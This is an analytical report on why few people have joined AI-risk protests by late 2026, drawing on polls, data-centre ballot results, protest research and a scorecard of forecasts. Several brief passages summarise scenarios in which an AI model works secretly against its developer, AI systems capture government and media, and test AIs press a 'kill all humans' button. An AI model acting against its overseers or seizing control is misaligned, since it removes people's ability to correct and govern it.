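The largest show of support for stopping superintelligence has been a petition, the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published it in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The first signatories included Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

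Signing MIRI's pledge to march in Washington is a much bigger commitment than signing the statement, and by the end of May 2026 the pledge had only about one name for every hundred signatures on the statement. The comparison is crude because the statement had famous backers and signatories from all over the world, many of whom could never get to Washington. Still, if about 1% of signatories would march, a crowd of 10,000 would require a petition with a million names.

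QuitGPT, the campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, had about 17,000 sign-ups in early February 2026. A month later, after OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon for classified work, the campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part, including people who only shared the message on social media. Anthropic's Claude went to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend. Many of those who left ChatGPT switched to another chatbot, so the boycott is poor evidence of opposition to AI.

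A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco.

### The 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and opponents of development won 40 of them, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

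Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists four Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned all data centres. A campaigner told Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that several of the Ohio measures got more than 70% of the vote.

Referendums on data centres are likely to be held where people are already angry about them, so these margins can't be generalised to the whole country. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in exit polls, big majorities of voters nationally, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre built in their community.

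Data centres also came up in races for higher office. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate seat for the Democrats, had called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers". In Georgia, after months of argument over electricity bills, Democrats took control of the commission that regulates utilities for the first time since 1996. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause on construction. Leading the Future, a political network with about $100 million from AI investors and executives, backed candidates in both parties but, in Ruddock's view, achieved little.

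It is much less clear that the issue decided any of these races. Six weeks before the election, Data Center Watch saw only limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently affects the result. Buchanan's polling firm found that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%, while CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The findings probably differ because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter who has to pick a single reason might name the economy, but still call data centres a major factor if the pollster allows several answers. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue.

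Voters who feel this way will readily vote against a data centre because they are already at the polling station, but giving up a Saturday to march is a much stricter test of how much they care about an issue.

### Do these channels replace marches or prepare for them?

One explanation for the small marches is that people have more effective ways to express their anger. A resident of Sunbury, Ohio, who wanted to keep out large data centres could vote for a ban in a few minutes and get it. Travelling to Washington to march would have taken a day or more and achieved less. Organisers reason similarly. *Protesters demand legislative action on data centers* (Altoona Mirror, 2026) reports that campaigners against data centres who protested in the Pennsylvania capitol in October urged people to become more involved in civic life before the midterms.

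Pi and colleagues argue that communities turn to more confrontational methods when consultation fails or isn't available. This fits the replacement argument, because it implies that people who can get what they want at a hearing won't march. However, the study includes only disputes in which people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, so it can't show how many people with a grievance did nothing.

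Opponents of the Stratos Project in Utah used several channels. County commissioners refused to hear public comment after the crowd grew unruly, and a resident who left the meeting "devastated" founded a group to force a referendum, as News From The States' *‘Protect the water, the air, the land’* (2026) reported. She later spoke at a rally at the state capitol. Many residents also paid $15 each to file objections to a transfer of water rights. By early June the developer had cut the plans in half, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). The rallies came after officials refused to hear public comment, which supports the replacement argument, but the same people also kept using other channels.

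The argument also applies better to data centres than to AI risk. No planning board can refuse permission to train a dangerous model, and none of the 41 ballot measures let voters ban superintelligence. People who fear extinction can sign petitions and write to politicians, but those options would hardly satisfy someone who expects to die. They therefore have fewer substitutes for marching than people who fear for their water supply, yet they haven't turned out in larger numbers.

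The opposite argument is that hearings, strikes and referendums build the networks that later fill marches. People who have fought a data centre together have each other's phone numbers, know who can speak in public and have learned that turning up works. Such networks can last. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces the November votes partly to years of work by Black environmental organisers. If each of the 833 groups active in March 2026 sent twelve people to Washington, the crowd would number about 10,000.

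Some links between causes already exist. Humans First, SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and PauseAI all endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a March 2026 statement of principles, according to the signatory list published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). But endorsing a statement takes an organisation almost no effort, and the October walkout didn't draw big crowds despite its impressive list of partners. Many data-centre groups also exist to stop one building, so they have less reason to keep meeting if they win.

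So far the evidence favours the replacement argument, at least for data centres, because opponents have won locally and the big marches haven't come. A national protest could test the two arguments. Towns that have already banned data centres should send few people if local victories replace marches, but more than places that never had a fight if local fights build networks. The July day of action couldn't test this, because people went to sites near their homes instead of gathering in one city.

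## Why have so few worried people marched?

About three-quarters of Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, yet the largest known AI risk protest drew at most about 1,000 people. One reason is that most worried people care more about other issues. Another is that hardly any of them have been invited to march by someone they know, and those who have been can see that one more marcher will make little difference.

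### Concern is common but rarely a priority

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 71% thought AI would leave the United States with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024 (*More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*). The share rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, according to Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

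Fear of extinction is also widespread, but the figures depend heavily on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Three weeks later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. People can be somewhat concerned about a danger they think unlikely, so the 33% figure is probably a better guide to how many take extinction seriously.

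Fewer people want to halt AI than worry about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults surveyed between 24 and 28 September thought AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. PauseAI's demand is closest to the second answer, and 30% of American adults is about 80 million people.

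General concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023. In surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer, and it was 52% again in June 2026. Yet protests in San Francisco grew from dozens of people in early 2024 to a few hundred by July 2026. That growth must have come mainly from something other than rising concern, such as better organisation or a stronger sense of urgency among people who were already worried.

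Many people worry about AI, but they rank it below most other issues. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation by the Democratic-leaning polling firm Blue Rose Research with data up to March 2026, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year, but from a very low starting point. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April only 6% of senior congressional staffers thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

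The dramatic AI news of September doesn't seem to have changed this ranking much. At the end of October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reported that half of registered voters called the economy "extremely important" and half said the same of healthcare. In Brent Buchanan's survey, AI was the main reason for about 1% of votes.

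Low salience can't be the whole explanation, because people don't always march about the issues they rank highest. The economy is the top issue in most American elections, but big marches about grocery prices are rare. People do march about the state of democracy. PBS News reported that about three in ten voters named it as the top issue in the AP Voter Poll, and the "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump drew millions. Those protesters cared intensely about the issue and had an opponent whom a crowd might embarrass.

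Some of the reported worry about AI is also shallow. Blue Rose Research found that 56% of people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about this happening for any reason. If people answered consistently, the second figure would be at least as high as the first, because it includes jobs lost to AI. Mentioning AI apparently prompted some people to report a worry they hadn't had in mind.

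Many people also expect AI to harm society more than it harms them. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In the ABC News poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. Someone who finds AI useful at work but fears for the country may well tell a pollster they are worried without wanting to march.

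The big polls of 2026 don't seem to have asked people whether they would join a protest about AI. The answers would have greatly overstated turnout anyway, because many people who intend to march don't go.

### The steps between sympathy and attendance

On 29 October 1983 about 550,000 people, nearly 4% of the Dutch population, gathered in The Hague to oppose the planned deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. The researchers Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed residents of one community near Amsterdam by telephone before and after the demonstration, and published the results in *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987). To find out where sympathisers drop out, they divided taking part into four steps.

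First, a person has to sympathise with the cause. Second, the campaign has to reach them, through the media, the post, an organisation or a friend. Third, they have to want to go, which depends on how much they value the goal, whether they think the demonstration will help, what their friends would think, and what they would have to give up to attend. Fourth, they have to overcome practical barriers, such as illness or work. The table gives rounded figures.

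| Step | People remaining, out of 100 residents | Lost at this step | Share of those remaining who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathised with the cause | 75 | 25 | 3 in 4 |
| Campaign reached them | 60 | 15 | 4 in 5 |
| Wanted to go | 10 | 50 | 1 in 6 |
| Went | 4 | 6 | 2 in 5 |

By far the biggest loss was at the third step, where five out of six sympathisers who knew about the demonstration didn't intend to go, even though it was one of the largest protests in Dutch history. Of those who did, more than half stayed at home. Klandermans and Oegema found that people who badly want to go will put up with more trouble to get there.

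The study had just over a hundred respondents, so the final 4% was four or five people. That share matches the national turnout well, but the proportions in the middle of the table could easily be wrong by several points. The campaign was also exceptionally successful, so these figures are close to a best case for any other movement.

The first step eliminates more people for AI than it did in the Netherlands, but not nearly enough to explain the small crowds. If 30% of American adults sympathise with a pause, and the Dutch proportions held for the remaining three steps, 1.6% of adults, or more than four million people, would march. Most of the losses must therefore come at later steps.

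The second step is probably where the AI movement falls furthest short. Dutch churches, trade unions and political parties helped organise the 1983 demonstration, and members of their branches all over the country could ask their neighbours to come. PauseAI US had about 30 local groups in April 2026 and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year. If each of the 30 could personally invite 1,000 sympathisers, which is a generous guess, they would reach 30,000 people. At the Dutch rates, 5,000 of those would want to go and 2,000 would turn up, but they would live all over the United States. News coverage reaches far more people than local groups do, but most of it appears after a protest.

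At the Dutch rates, organisers would have to reach 150,000 sympathisers to get 10,000 people to march in Washington. The area has about five million adults, of whom perhaps 1.5 million would support a pause, so organisers would need to reach one in ten of those supporters. A well-funded campaign might manage that with online adverts, but an advert from an unknown group is a much weaker invitation than a request from a fellow churchgoer, and far fewer than one in six people who saw it would decide to go.

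The London march is a rough test of the third and fourth steps. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in September 2026, and at most about 1,000 marched in November, which is 5% if 20,000 signed up and 2% if 50,000 did. In the Dutch community, about 7% of the sympathisers the campaign reached went to The Hague. The gap is fairly small, especially as many people on PauseAI UK's list must live far from London. However, people who join a campaign are keener than the average sympathiser, so a larger share of them should have marched. PauseAI UK therefore seems to have lost more people at these steps than the Dutch peace movement did, but it fell much further short in how many people it reached.

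Travel is a bigger barrier in the United States than it was in the Netherlands, where almost everyone lives within a few hours of The Hague. The Americans most worried about AI are concentrated around San Francisco, and for them a march in Washington means a flight and probably a hotel. Some people also have professional reasons to stay away. An appeal for San Francisco's July march tried to reassure employees of AI companies who feared that someone would photograph them, that their managers would find out or that other marchers would call them hypocrites. It suggested persuading ten colleagues to come too, so that no individual would stand out.

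### Why one more marcher seems to make no difference

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If a march helped bring about a pause in AI development, everyone would be safer, including those who stayed at home. Each person therefore has a reason to let others march. If they all reason like this, nobody marches and they are all worse off. This is the collective action problem, and people who benefit without contributing are called free riders.

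A purely self-interested person should march only if *pB* > *C*, where *B* is what a pause is worth to that person, *p* is the probability that their attendance decides whether it happens, and *C* is the cost of going. Someone might value their own survival at $10 million and be certain that only a pause will save them. If the chance that one extra marcher tips the outcome is one in a hundred million, attending is worth ten cents to them, far less than the price of a train ticket.

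The result changes if the same person also cares about everyone else. A one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving eight billion people saves 80 lives in expectation, for the price of a train ticket. So concern for others can make it reasonable to march against extinction even if one person's influence is tiny. But nobody knows *p*, which might be a thousand times smaller. An altruist might also do more good by giving the price of the ticket to a campaign.

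Olson's main remedy was to offer participants something that free riders can't have. A trade union can give strike pay only to its members. Protest organisers have less to offer, but marches can be fun and people enjoy seeing their friends there. San Francisco's July march had a band, and PauseAI has scheduled protests alongside conferences. Such rewards work best on people who already know someone in the movement. This may be one reason almost everyone at San Francisco's March protest knew someone else there.

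The collective action problem alone can't explain why AI protests in particular are small, because every movement faces it. Someone who opposed cruise missiles in 1983 had no more chance of tipping the outcome than someone who opposes superintelligence today, but half a million people protested in The Hague. People also march out of anger, duty or solidarity, and those motives don't depend much on their chance of tipping the outcome. Churches and unions were good at appealing to these motives. The AI movement has few organisations that can do the same, so free riding probably hurts it more.

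### How thresholds can hide a potential crowd

People may also be waiting for others to go first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have started.

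Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people on the verge of a riot, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. Then the person with threshold 1 joins, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks the window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Someone surveying the opinions of the two crowds could hardly tell them apart, even though 100 people riot in the first and only one in the second.

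Let *F*(*r*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *r*, where *r* is a share of the crowd. If *r* are taking part now, *F*(*r*) will take part next, so participation stops changing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original crowd this happens only when everyone has joined, but after the change it happens at 1%.

If the model is roughly right, polls are a poor guide to turnout. They measure how many people are worried, while turnout depends on whether the people who join make the crowd large enough to meet the next person's threshold. A small march could come from a population in which few people would ever protest, or from one in which a million people are each waiting for a few thousand others to march first. Under the model, a crowd could also grow very quickly after a shock that lowers many people's thresholds at once.

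Unlike rioters, most marchers decide whether to join before they can see the crowd, so they have to guess its size from the last march, the publicity and their friends' plans. Granovetter also considered crowds in which people give more weight to friends than to strangers, which probably describes AI protests better. If most people march only when a friend does, turnout can stall once the marchers' friends have joined, even if many people who know no one in the movement would be willing to come.

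Experimental evidence for thresholds is mixed. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues told some university students in Hong Kong how many of their fellow students planned to join the city's annual democracy march in 2016. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had expected became less likely to go. The threshold model predicts the opposite, while Olson's free riding fits the result. But Hong Kong's democracy marches had drawn large crowds for years, so students could assume that the march would succeed without them. Someone deciding whether to join 300 people outside OpenAI's office can't assume that, and may worry more about looking odd.

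### MIRI's conditional march

MIRI's pledge to march in Washington, which takes effect only if 100,000 people sign, is a remedy for this kind of waiting. Economists call this an assurance contract. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works the same way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. In Granovetter's model, if 100,000 people would each march only if the other 99,999 did, none of them would go because nobody would start, but a conditional pledge could bring them all.

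The pledge does less to prevent free riding. Once 100,000 people have signed, any one of them can stay home without noticeably shrinking the march, and MIRI has no way to make them come. In the Dutch study, only two in five people who intended to go went. At that rate, 100,000 pledges would produce about 40,000 marchers. The true rate could be lower, because people sign without knowing the date and might wait years for it. But reaching the target would make news and attract people who had never signed.

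The count rose from 711 around the beginning of 2026 to 1,056 at the end of May. At that pace, MIRI would need roughly a century to reach its target of 100,000, though a surge of interest in September may have increased the pace. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that reaching the target could take months or years, and that MIRI will turn to "other strategies instead" if it fails.

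The case for a conditional march is that it requires little up front and avoids a public flop. Signing takes half a minute, and MIRI doesn't have to book a stage or hire stewards until it knows people will come. The designer of the pledge page, who doesn't speak for MIRI, also argues that a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000. Both would require recruiting far beyond the people who already worry about AI safety, and asking famous supporters for favours they may not grant twice. The designer thinks the larger march would be worth much more, because a politician who spoke up about extinction would then clearly represent a mass of people.

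One objection is that a single threshold makes no use of people who would join a smaller march. If 10,000 people signed, they would be enough for the protest that AI 2027 predicted, but the pledge wouldn't bring any of them to Washington. At least one supporter has said they would fly there for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000, though others would no doubt join a smaller march. Separate targets for different cities, or a first target of 10,000, would make use of those people. The website mentions possible smaller marches elsewhere, but only as an addition to a big one in Washington.

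Critics also doubt that small marches do any harm. Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone, and nobody would remember it if it had failed. The example is weak evidence, because people don't remember the lone protesters who got nowhere, but it suggests that tiny protests that fail are usually just forgotten. Small marches also give organisers practice and help supporters get to know each other. A public counter that stays near 1% of its target may discourage people more than a small march would.

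The wording also puts off some potential marchers. The page says that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and adds that this is not hyperbole. One sympathiser who put the probability of that outcome below 50% hesitated to join a march that would make this claim on behalf of all its participants. Another disagreed with the claim but pledged anyway. The designer considers the current text provisional and expects a march of 100,000 would need a broader message.

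PauseAI UK has taken the opposite approach, marching with whoever comes and trying to attract more people next time. About as many people may have marched in London on 21 November as had pledged by May to march in Washington. The unconditional approach has achieved more so far, since the people in London turned up, but it has not yet drawn a crowd of 10,000. Someone who marches with PauseAI can also sign MIRI's pledge.

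### Should the marches be broader?

Organisers could try to attract more people by welcoming every complaint about AI, but some of those who fear extinction would then stay away. One first-time protester at London's February march was open to attending another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised jointly with a group the protester disliked. The protester objected to what their presence would communicate. If journalists describe a march as an attack on technology billionaires, someone who came because they feared extinction has added to the numbers for a different cause.

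Slogans can cause the same trouble. One chant in February told chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement, which infuriated the first-time protester. PauseAI UK's members later argued at length about whether to use the word "techbro", and those against it seem to have won. Many people who fear superintelligence work in technology or have friends who do, and otherwise like what the industry makes.

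Supporters of broad marches reply that the marches are meant for the public and the press, not for people who already spend their time thinking about superintelligence. A full-time PauseAI volunteer who attended the February march thought that sharing it with other groups had increased turnout with little loss of focus. The volunteer also thought that people who fear losing power over their own lives to AI could readily understand how humanity might lose control altogether. The appeal for San Francisco's July march argued that people who dislike crude slogans should come anyway, because if they all stay at home, only crude slogans will be left.

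The polls give only limited support to the idea that a march needs a broad message to be large. In the ABC News poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction, so a march about both could draw on more people. But the third of American adults who saw a high risk of extinction amounts to about 90 million people. The movement already has many people who agree with it, and a crowd of 10,000 would need only one in 9,000 of them.

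A coalition could supply organisations that know how to bring people to a march. The Dutch peace movement had a narrow demand, to keep out the missiles, and a wide range of organisers. The March for Life, an annual demonstration against abortion in Washington, also has a narrow demand. Its organisers are less varied, but it has often drawn tens of thousands of people, many of whom come with a church or a Catholic school. A march can therefore be large without taking up every related complaint, but it probably needs groups that will recruit their own members.

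Irreplaceable's October walkout had a single demand and many partners, but it was a poor test of this idea because it fell on a working day. A Saturday march with coaches chartered by a union would be a much better test.

A broad coalition would also have to avoid looking partisan. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. Left-wing speeches could drive many of them away. But Republicans are less worried about extinction. In the ABC News poll, 24% of them see a high risk, compared with 40% of Democrats, so the crowd at a march focused only on extinction might lean left even if every speaker avoided party politics.

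## What did AI 2027 and other scenarios predict about the public, and what came true?

AI is unpopular and many Americans fear it will take jobs, as the AI Futures Project predicted in 2025. But the 10,000-person protest it predicted for Washington by the end of 2026 had not happened as of 6 December. Neither AI 2027 nor an earlier story by its lead author predicted that the biggest public fight over AI would be about data centres.

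### The Washington protest in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds more and more capable AI, includes "a 10,000 person anti-AI protest in DC" in its chapter for late 2026, "AI Takes Some Jobs". OpenBrain has just released a model ten times cheaper than its previous one, and the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. People who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal, and the stock market has gone up 30% in a year, but many people fear that the next AIs will take their jobs.

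The story contains nothing else about the anti-AI protest, which has no organiser, stated demand or effect on later events. The marchers' motive is evidently fear for jobs, which the same sentence mentions. Nothing suggests that they are worried about extinction, and the public in the story doesn't hear until October 2027 that one of OpenBrain's models may be out of control.

The deadline for the predicted protest is 31 December 2026, since the scenario's next chapter begins in January 2027. The AI Futures Project called its forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because it could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The protest prediction isn't based on any such trend. The figure of 10,000 has no footnote or calculation behind it, and it looks like a round number that the writers found plausible. It would be harsh to count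 the prediction as wrong if 8,000 people marched, but no AI protest in Washington is known to have come close to that size.

### What the public does after 2026

The later chapters of AI 2027 make several predictions about public opinion for specific dates, none of which has arrived yet. In the scenario, OpenBrain releases a cheap AI in July 2027 that does better work than the typical OpenBrain employee. The public still sees AI as a plot by big technology companies to steal jobs, and 25% of people approve of OpenBrain while 60% disapprove. Ten percent of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend. By August the White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on beating China.

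AI 2027 describes a huge public backlash in October 2027, after a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo suggesting that OpenBrain's secret new model is working against the company. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify the backlash. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, whether because of jobs, loss of control or dangerous capabilities. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. People who fear extinction and people who fear unemployment are on the same side, but the scenario doesn't describe them marching.

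The story then splits into two endings. In both, a committee of executives and officials votes on what to do about the suspect model, under the same public pressure. The vote is 6–4 to slow down in one ending and 6–4 to carry on in the other, so even a furious public is not enough to settle the matter in this story.

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the public mood becomes more hostile even though people "can't agree on an exact complaint". By February 2028, job losses are accelerating and populists in both parties want stricter controls. AI is voters' top issue in the March primaries, and most want it to stop. OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%, oddly higher than before the scandal, although the company has shut down the suspect model by then. A superhuman AI released in May has instructions to improve public sentiment, and a treaty with China in July makes Americans optimistic. The next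 street protests take place in China around 2030 and are about democracy.

Opposition fades even faster in AI 2027's race ending. Most Americans support talks with China in November 2027, when China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses. By mid-2028, AI is managing the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs, and they mock the AI safety community. In 2030, AI-run factories spread into residential areas. Their pollution "would have sparked resistance earlier", but by then AI has captured the government and the media.

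Some current figures fall within the story's range for 2027 and 2028. *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that 26% of Americans view AI positively and 46% negatively, a net score of −20. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 39% were pessimistic. But these are opinions of AI, and people may judge the leading company differently.

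The prediction that 20% will call AI the most important problem is much further from being true. AI did not appear in the Gallup ranking that McGuire cites, and only about 1% of voters gave it as their main reason for voting in November 2026. But an emergency can push an issue up the list within weeks, as the coronavirus did in early 2020. The alarming AI news of September 2026 was the closest event so far to the story's leak, and it hardly changed voters' priorities. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the fictional leak is much more frightening.

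### Kokotajlo's 2021 story about 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, wrote an earlier scenario called *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). It covers the next five years one at a time, treating each finished year as fact before starting on the next. It includes no street protests. Some workers lose their jobs to AI in 2026, but he thought this would be much like earlier waves of automation.

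The public's main problem in the story is propaganda. By 2024, political campaigns and foreign governments use AI to find which messages change people's minds, while technology companies use it to censor posts and nudge users towards approved opinions. A "growing, bipartisan movement" objects, and Russia tries to split it by setting those who fear censorship against those who fear foreign interference. By 2026, the internet has separated into territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, each with its own censorship. Most people stay in one and adopt its opinions.

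Kokotajlo also predicted how people would react to evidence that AI could be dangerous. In his scenario for 2025, researchers find that some AIs will press a "kill all humans" button in certain situations. The press covers it, but people aren't shocked, because researchers can also set up situations in which the AIs refuse. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, many treat them as friends, and conversations in which chatbots describe their feelings go viral.

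Kokotajlo reviewed the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said of propaganda, "I think I basically missed this", though he thought the effect might be larger than anyone can measure. A few years earlier, he had commented under the essay that he was already less worried about it. The divided internet did not appear either. He had expected left-leaning technology companies to moderate more and more heavily until conservatives built their own internet. Instead, heavy moderation went out of fashion, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies moved towards Donald Trump.

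He did better on chatbots. He told Collier that billions of people were already using them, far more than he had predicted, and that he had been partly right about how chatbots would talk about themselves. Collier agreed that researchers had staged many tests of treacherous AI behaviour in 2025 and that people had then argued about what the results meant, but neither mentioned protest.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander was even more generous, writing that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions, including a predicted rise in AI propaganda that had not happened. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so this is not an outside opinion. The praise is fair on technology, since Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, AI agents and limits on chip exports to China, but his predictions about the public were much less accurate.

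The 2021 essay doesn't mention marches, which looks right so far if protests of a few hundred people are too small for such a story to include. But it never explicitly predicted that there would be no protests, so the omission doesn't count for much as a forecast.

### Unrest after mass unemployment

In February 2026 the financial research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. Its opening calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" (reprinted in OODA Loop, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*). In Euronews's (2026) summary of the scenario, AI agents write all computer code by 2027, and displaced office workers crowd into worse-paid jobs, where wages also fall. The United States enters a recession in mid-2027, and unemployment passes 10% in 2028.

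In Citrini's memo, protests come after the job losses. A movement called Occupy Silicon Valley blockades the entrances to OpenAI's and Anthropic's San Francisco offices for weeks, and it is still growing when the memo ends. These protesters are reacting to a slump that has already happened, while the marchers in AI 2027 are worried about the next wave of AI during a stock market boom. If people mostly protest about harm they have already suffered, Citrini's order of events is more realistic.

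The published criticism focused on the economics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities accused Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics. If Citadel is right, there will be no mass unemployment in 2028 for Occupy Silicon Valley to protest.

People have already protested outside these offices, but for other reasons. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a demonstration at OpenAI's headquarters against its contract with the Pentagon. Protesters chalked messages on the pavement and chanted "Quit your job!" at employees. One, dressed as a robot, had worked in the technology industry and feared weapons that could kill without a human decision. Stop AI blockaded OpenAI's doors for yet another reason. The protest Citrini described was similar in kind but much larger, and had a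 new motive.

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, also thinks job losses are the most likely basis for a bigger movement. In a discussion of possible AI labour protests in the United States, he said the existing protests might be signs of a more general backlash, but thought a large movement would need one central grievance.

### A war over superior machines

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis made a far more extreme prediction in *The Artilect War* (2005). He expected humanity to split into Cosmists, who want to build machines with godlike intelligence ("artilects"), and Terrans, who think the danger of extermination is too great.

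De Garis argued that the Terrans would eventually attack the Cosmists, because they would have to act before the machines became too powerful to stop. The Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. He extrapolated from the rising death tolls of major wars and concluded that billions of people would die, probably in the second half of this century.

De Garis is the only one of these writers who expected the fear of extinction itself to cause mass conflict. His prediction is for decades from now, and the events of 2026 offer little support for it. If he were right, the people most afraid of extinction should be the readiest to excuse violence. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the man who attacked Sam Altman's house drew on the same writing about extinction that worries many AI safety researchers. But AI safety insiders condemned the attack, and the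 people who celebrated it were mostly outsiders who dislike AI.

### Other scenarios and predictions

McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, AI also dominates the primaries in spring 2028. McGuire admits that most Americans would find the idea absurd today, but expects AI to affect jobs, society and security sooner than they think.

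The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, so it can't be scored in the same way, and a lack of protests would not count against it. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists slower research, more openness from AI companies and a wider spread of power as the main parts of the plan.

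Some scenarios also imply that a protest about jobs is unlikely. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios. In one, companies take years to fit AI into complicated work, and investors lose interest in funding ever larger training facilities. Workers in that scenario would have less reason to march on Washington, although residents might still object to the data centres already under construction.

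### Scorecard

The table shows the status of each prediction as of 6 December 2026. "Partly met" means a prediction was right in general but wrong about the issue, the date or the scale.

| Scenario | Claim about the public | Due | Outcome so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | A bipartisan movement opposes AI propaganda and censorship | 2024 | Worry about AI is bipartisan, but mostly about other things | Partly met |
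| *What 2026 looks like* | Evidence of dangerous AI behaviour fails to shock people | 2025 | Researchers published such evidence, and protests stayed tiny | Met |
| *What 2026 looks like* | Hundreds of millions of people regularly use chatbots | 2026 | More than a billion use AI | Met |
| *What 2026 looks like* | The internet splits into ideological territories | 2026 | Left and right still share the main platforms | Not met |
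| AI 2027 | Many people fear AI will take their jobs | Late 2026 | Most Americans expect fewer jobs, and about a quarter of workers fear for their own | Met |
| AI 2027 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | 31 Dec 2026 | No known protest there has come close | Not met so far |
| AI 2027 | The leading AI company has a net approval of −35% | July 2027 | AI in general is at about −20% | Not due |
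| AI 2027 | 20% call AI the most important problem | Oct 2027 | Very few do | Not due |
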